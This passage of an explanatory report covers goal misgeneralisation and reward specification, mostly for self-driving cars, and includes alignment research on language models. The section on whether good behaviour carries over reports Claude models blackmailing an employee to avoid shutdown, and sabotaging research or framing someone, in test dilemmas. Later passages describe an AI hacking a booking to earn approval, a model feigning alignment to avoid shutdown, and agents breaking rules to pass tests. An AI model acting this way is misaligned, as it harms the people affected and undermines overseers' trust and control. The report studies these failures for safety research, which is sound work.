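Checking the rule against new recordings wouldn't reveal the fault, because a human is driving in those too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that in the recordings, the road hazard causes both the braking and the light. Once the car is driving, a hazard no longer turns on the light unless the car has already responded to it.

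The two cars are an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, for example, they showed the expert's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than policies trained without it, but they scored lower when they played the game.

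They also reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and colleagues on cars trained by imitation in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the two policies received the car's recent path as an input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

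The policy with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied widely, so the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, but that policy also did worse on the other measures of driving.

Covering the dashboard works if the designers already know that the light is the problem. A car's recent history is harder to remove, because without it the software can't estimate how fast a pedestrian is moving, as happened in Tempe. De Haan and colleagues therefore look for the inputs that affect the expert's choices. They train one network to drive with every possible selection of inputs. Three inputs, such as the light, the car's speed and the view ahead, give 2³, or 8, selections. They then compare the selections by letting the network drive with them, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different selections lead to different actions.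 If the light were on but the road ahead were empty, the expert would not brake, which would show that the light doesn't affect the expert's choice.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved. In one well-known case, a policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and in another, it learns to repeat its previous action. Each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame feedback, in which a car's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. The causal explanation suggests looking for misleading inputs, while the feedback explanation suggests collecting corrections from a human in those situations. Such corrections can help under either explanation, but they are expensive.

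Whether the brake-light car has the wrong *goal* is debatable. It could probably learn to brake for people with a little more training, so it meets one of Shah and colleagues' conditions. But "brake if already braking" looks more like a faulty reflex than a goal.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Language models have a similar gap between training and use. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to behave well mostly through ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools and took no actions on its own. Its researchers then tested models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models blackmailed an employee after learning that he was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair.

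*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the training. One sign is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name should not affect what is right, just as the coin's position should not have affected its value.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sizes are in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

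| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and better reasoning about it | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In every example in the second row, the AI did the right thing in a situation much like the test, but these examples barely helped. This may be because a refusal alone fits many rules, including "don't take bait that looks like this", while an explanation of why sabotage would be wrong fits fewer.

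Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Training on the advice data worked better in the audits, even though that data never put the AI itself in a dilemma.

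Two other training methods also improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations that didn't require them, and the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. Adding the tools resembles moving the coin in 2% of levels, because both vary a feature that had been nearly constant in training.

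The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

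Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found better generalisation. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These findings may be compatible with Lindsey's, because a method can reduce deception on several tests and still do nothing about a problem nobody has named. Similarly, a car trained to brake for jaywalkers in every city might still not recognise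 someone lying in the road.

### Does the car really have a goal?

If a car brakes for people only at crossings, engineers might say its goal is to avoid hitting people at crossings. Researchers disagree about whether a statement like this describes something inside the machine or just summarises its behaviour.

Shah and colleagues take the second view and define goals by behaviour alone. By their definition, the car had several goals during training because its behaviour fitted all of them, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real one. Hubinger and colleagues use the narrower term *mesa-optimisation* for a trained system that contains its own search process with an explicit objective. On this stricter view, a network that only links images of people on stripes to braking has no goal.

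Langosco and colleagues take a position in between. They ask which better predicts a system's behaviour: the assumption that it is an *agent* pursuing some reward R, or the assumption that it is a *device* following a fixed rule d. Each assumption gives a probability for the observed behaviour τ, averaged over the possible rewards or rules according to how plausible each was beforehand (η):

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

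If the first probability is higher on average, but the system earns little of the intended reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose a car meets ten people at crossings and ten elsewhere, and brakes only for the ones at crossings. An agent whose goal is a quick trip without hitting anyone at a crossing, and who acts on that goal 95% of the time, would produce this record with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A device that brakes at random half the time would produce it about once in a million tries. But a device that brakes whenever its camera detects stripes and a person together would produce it every time. Whether to conclude that the car has the goal therefore depends on how plausible that last device seemed beforehand, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

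An agent may also have no single goal. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with a particular location.

The man between the vans is in the same danger whether the car has learned a goal or a reflex. But the two views suggest different predictions about untested roads. On a wet road, a car with a goal would brake earlier for someone at a crossing, and might steer away if its brakes failed, while a car with a reflex would brake at the usual distance and slide. Engineers can test these predictions in simulation.

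A wrong goal could also affect decisions other than braking. If the car can plan its route, and stopping for people slows it down, it might choose streets without crossings, where pedestrians cross wherever they can and the car doesn't brake for them. A car with an equally bad reflex wouldn't seek out such streets, so a capable car with the wrong goal could be more dangerous.

Behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the goal. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable AI systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal and behaves well because it predicts it would be shut down otherwise. Lindsey argues for examining a model's internal activity directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This would be useful for a driving network even if nobody suspected it of deception.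 If an internal signal rose before the car braked for people at crossings but stayed flat for people between parked vans, engineers could find the fault before anyone got hurt.

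## Would another way of giving the goal avoid the problem?

So far in this report, the car has received its goal through a reward function, a hand-written rule or a set of examples. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed other ways to tell a machine what to do. The table compares four of them by what each one fixes and what people still have to get right.

| Approach | What it fixes | What people still have to get right |
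|---|---|---|
| Formal driving rules | Saved time can't justify an unsafe distance | Assumptions about brakes, roads and other people |
| A hard limit on expected harm | A bigger reward can't justify more harm | How to measure harm, and how much to allow |
| Learning the goal from people | The car doesn't take the written reward literally | The model of how people choose and rate things |
| A plain-language standard | It covers situations that nobody listed | Who applies the words, and when |

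### Driving rules with a proof

With a reward function, enough saved time can outweigh a risk, but a car given a minimum distance has to keep it however late the passenger is. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such rules, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They started from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

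The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a before it responds, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. The formula is the distance the rear car travels before it stops, minus the distance the front car travels before it stops.

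Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never runs into the one ahead if it brakes whenever the gap falls below a safe distance. The gap has to shrink past that distance before any crash, and at that moment the car still has room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to confirm the result for cars travelling along a lane.

A person standing in the road is like a front car with a speed of zero. If the car doesn't accelerate before it responds, it can stop within a distance d as long as

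$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Suppose a row of parked vans hides the pavement, so a man who steps out may be only 10 metres ahead when the car first detects him. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is

$$v = -3 + \sqrt{129} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s} \approx 30 \text{ km/h}$$

At 50 km/h, the car would need 23 metres to stop and would still be travelling at about 45 km/h when it reached him. The safe speed depends heavily on the assumptions:

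| What changes | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 km/h |
| The car takes 1 second to respond | 23 km/h |
| A slippery road halves its braking | 23 km/h |
| The man appears 5 metres ahead | 19 km/h |
| All three | 12 km/h |

If the engineers assume full braking but the road is slippery, the car will follow its rule exactly, pass the vans at 30 km/h, and still hit the man at about 21 km/h.

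### What does the proof leave out?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car following RSS will never *cause* a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car with others on every side can't stop them from hitting it, and the researchers point out that avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the car park. Their promise requires assumptions about how other people will behave.

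One of those assumptions is that a pedestrian the car can't see won't step into its path. RSS includes it because planning for the worst in every hidden space would make the car too cautious. As written, RSS therefore doesn't impose the 30 km/h limit. If the man between the vans does step out, his behaviour counts as unreasonable under RSS and the car isn't at fault. The PDMS driving score has a similar gap, because it counts only at-fault collisions.

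Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the values in the formulas. A regulator could choose values that make cars slow down beside parked vans, but no proof can settle how much delay is worth accepting to protect people who step out. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in formal logic, makes the related point that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

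The assumptions about physics cause trouble too. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined them in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, as part of a project to improve RSS. Worn brakes, cold tyres, a slope or a bend can all reduce a car's braking, and the car can't measure all of these exactly. The guarantee fails on an icy hill if engineers haven't allowed for one, but if they allow for one everywhere, the car will keep such long gaps that few people will want to use it. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing roads and weather into narrow sets of conditions and proving safety within each set. The car then has to recognise which conditions it is in, and it may get this wrong.

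They also found a case where the original formula gives too small a gap. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the front one starts to brake at 4 metres per second squared. The rear car starts to brake a second later, at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is shorter than the front car's, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains on the front one for the first two seconds, and it needs a gap of 4 metres to avoid a crash. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder.

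### Can responsible design avoid the alignment problem?

The *alignment problem* is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) argued that most machine learning then in use was safe from it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the problem is real for agents that learn by trial and error on public roads, and conclude that this kind of training is unsafe, even with the technology of 2020. In their example, designers reward a fleet for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. One day, all the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed. The designers had forgotten to reward the cars for carrying anyone.

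They consider two other kinds of training safe. One is learning from recorded data, such as recordings of human drivers. The learner can't change the recordings, so it can't manipulate the world to raise its score. The other is trial and error in a simulator, provided that a person can tell by looking whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

The proof about recorded data checks only the situations in the recordings and ignores what the learner does in them, so every possible policy passes. A car that had learned to brake when its dashboard brake light was on would count as safe, although it would run people over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may cause harm later, but they attribute this to misuse or to side effects such as drivers losing their jobs, which doesn't cover a car that hits someone because it learned the wrong rule.

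The result about simulators depends on how much a person can check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one drive in a million goes wrong, a reviewer has to watch

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

simulated drives and find no fault in any of them. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours. If the simulated streets contain no jaywalkers, the reviewer still won't find out how the car treats them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also concede that people may not notice some harms, and they leave that problem to later work.

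### A limit instead of a price

A penalty sets a price on harm, while a constraint limits the amount, so higher fares can't justify more collisions. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, designers give the agent a reward and a separate cost, such as the number of collisions. If J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost, training looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

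The designers choose the limit d, and training typically adjusts λ, the fine for each unit of cost, until the agent meets it.

But the car may cause as much harm as the limit allows. If it drives more safely than it has to, training lowers λ, and driving faster becomes worthwhile again. The limit also applies to average harm, so a car could drive dangerously past one school and still meet the limit by driving very safely on 99 other streets.

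Designers who set a limit on harm still have to measure it. In the earlier example of two streets, the car's recorder logged 0.00198 collisions per trip on the smooth street and 0.0015 on the cobbled one. A limit of 0.0018 logged collisions per trip would rule out the smooth street and allow the cobbled one, even though the cobbled street was more dangerous.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a simple method related to this one. A simulated robot had 40 steps to clean four dirty squares on a five-by-five grid. It could carry the dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the squares that didn't look dirty, so covering dirt raised the score as much as removing it. Under the true goal, only dirt that reached the bin counted.

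| At the end of the run | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with a penalty for tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that looked clean | 23 | 23 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |

The second robot lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt or finished the run still carrying some. Half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's results fell back towards those of the first robot, so the penalty alone doesn't seem to have been enough.

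This was a fixed price, so the experiment doesn't show how well a hard limit works. Osei does prove what a limit would achieve in this grid. Every square that stops looking dirty involves either a delivery or one of the two tricks, so if the robot may use at most K tricks,

$$\text{dirt delivered} \ge \text{gain in squares that look clean} - K$$

If K were zero, any rise in the sensor's count would mean that the robot had delivered at least that much dirt. But a robot that never moves also satisfies the inequality, because both sides are zero, just as a parked car satisfies a ban on killing pedestrians.

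The guarantee also requires a complete list of tricks. Osei could write one because the grid allowed only two tricks, but city streets allow many more. The study used a single layout, and its results are slightly inconsistent. It says the second robot used neither trick, but reports one unit of cost and no covering. By the study's own definitions, the robot must have finished the run with dirt it hadn't delivered.

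### Treating the reward as a clue

A car could also treat its reward function as evidence of what its designers meant. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed this in 2017 and called it *inverse reward design*. If R̃ is the reward that the designers wrote and R* is the one they intended, the car estimates how likely each possible intention is:

$$P(R^* \mid \tilde{R}) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*)\,P(R^*)$$

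P(R*) is how plausible the intention was beforehand. P(R̃ | R*) is the chance that designers with that intention would have written R̃. The method assumes this chance is high if R̃ leads to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind.

Suppose every pedestrian on the training streets uses a marked crossing, and the designers write a formula that penalizes the car for hitting people at crossings. On those streets, the formula works equally well whether the designers want to protect everyone or only people at crossings, so they might have written it in either case. The car therefore can't infer from the formula which they meant.

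When the car later meets the man between the vans, it has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose braking loses 1 point, and hitting him loses 1,000 if the designers wanted to protect everyone. Braking is then better if the car gives that intention a probability above 0.1%.

This approach suits the way designers work. The teams that Knox and colleagues contacted had adjusted their weights until the trained car drove well. A tiny collision penalty is therefore fairly good evidence that the car drove acceptably in their tests, but weak evidence that they considered collisions unimportant.

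The car can consider only the intentions its software can represent. If the software doesn't distinguish a person from a pile of boxes, the car can't evaluate whether its designers cared about the difference. The car may also become too cautious. If it treats every unfamiliar object as possibly important, it might brake for each plastic bag, much like the robots that froze in crowds.

### When the car misunderstands people

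Uncertainty about the goal doesn't help if the car misinterprets the evidence. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, explains that considering several possible rewards helps an agent with questions that training left open. In her example, an agent that never encountered lava in training shouldn't conclude that lava is harmless. But she warns that if people's feedback is systematically biased, the agent will still infer the wrong goal.

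For instance, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking page and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which rewards the hack.

A taxi could make the same mistake about pedestrians. Suppose it uses star ratings to learn whether passengers mind when it drives very close to people. It assumes that passengers would give five stars to 10% of such trips if they mind and 90% if they don't. In fact they do mind, but most of them are looking at their phones and don't notice, so 80% of these trips get five stars.

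Each five-star rating multiplies the odds that passengers don't mind by nine, and each lower rating divides them by nine. If the odds start out even, after ten trips they are

$$9^{8-2} = 531{,}441 \text{ to } 1$$

The car is now almost certain of something false, and more ratings would make it even more certain. To correct this, the engineers would have to add to its model that passengers often aren't watching. They might also ask pedestrians, who bear most of the risk but don't rate the trip.

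The same thing can happen to language models. Dragan describes a study in which training on human feedback improved a model's ratings while its actual performance got worse, because evaluators found its work harder to judge.

### A standard in plain words

British law holds human drivers to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, which is much vaguer than any of these formulas. According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles which ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as such a driver.

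The UK government published draft safety principles for automated vehicles on 17 June 2026. Officials will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle for public roads, according to the consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft has ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles cover control of the vehicle, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. When the consultation opened, the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under a 2018 act (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

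The words "careful and competent" cover many behaviours that no engineer has listed, such as slowing down beside parked vans and staying still when someone might be under the car. But a court usually applies the standard to a human driver after something has gone wrong, and that driver already had a fair idea of what it meant. A self-driving car has to act in a fraction of a second, so somebody has to turn the words into software beforehand.

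Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on this with Ford, argues that existing law largely shows how a self-driving car should behave. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that drivers owe other people a duty of care and may break a traffic rule only when they need to avoid a collision. A car may therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming, but it may not speed just because everyone else does. If someone runs a red light in front of it, it should do everything it can to avoid hitting them without endangering anyone else.

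Gerdes adds that RSS doesn't explicitly cover collisions that the car can't avoid, though the car will still do something when one occurs. Uber's software, for example, sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Gerdes says that when engineers break the duty of care down, they get simple rules about following distance and reasonable speed, which start to look like RSS. The plain-language standard then becomes a set of numbers again, with similar assumptions about brakes and visibility. Its original wording is still useful because a regulator or court can compare the numbers with it and decide that they aren't good enough, even if the car followed them exactly.

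An AI system could also apply the words itself. Dragan expects capable models to know what people would object to, but she says developers don't yet know how to turn that knowledge into the goal a model pursues. In her 2024 talk, she described asking a model whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer, but yes when it was limited to one word. Training models on the reasons for good behaviour has since looked promising, but Vaid's experiments show that some newer agents still break plainly worded rules to pass a test.

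### How often do robotaxis injure pedestrians?

Waymo's cars combine several imperfect specifications. The company trains its software with rewards and penalties, a separate layer checks each planned path, and remote staff answer queries sent by the car. Waymo's latest safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes that injured someone with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

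| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's cars were therefore in one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles, compared with one every 2.9 million for human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though Waymo had only seven such crashes. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 14 crashes, which would still make Waymo's rate roughly 85% lower than the human rate.

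Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human figures from police reports and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that last correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower.

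Independent researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes, though not specifically those involving pedestrians. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. Its rate was higher in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The IIHS study ended in 2024, and Waymo's own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

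Critics have raised several objections. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers, according to The Verge Today. Empty cars lower the overall injury rate because they have nobody inside to injure. This objection matters little for pedestrians, who are outside the car either way. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

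The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't prove that a car meets the "careful and competent" standard. Waymo can't compare its cars directly with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. But to match Waymo's record, sober, attentive drivers would have to be in pedestrian injury crashes about a thirteenth as often as the average driver.

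The data are also a proxy for the original goal. They count injuries, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. They also exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a stopped Waymo hid a woman from a driver in the next lane, and that driver hit her, the crash wouldn't count. Waymo leaves these crashes out because police data on human drivers do too, which makes the comparison fairer.

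Even so, the record is strong evidence that several imperfect specifications can work well together on ordinary city streets. How well they work depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses 1% of dangerous situations. If the misses are independent, all three layers fail together in one dangerous situation in a million. But if a shared flaw, such as relying on the same wrong label, makes all three miss one in a thousand, they fail together at least a thousand times as often.

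In Tempe, Uber's path planning and emergency braking relied on the same faulty predictions. Volvo's separate braking system could have responded to hazards that Uber's system missed, but Uber had switched it off.
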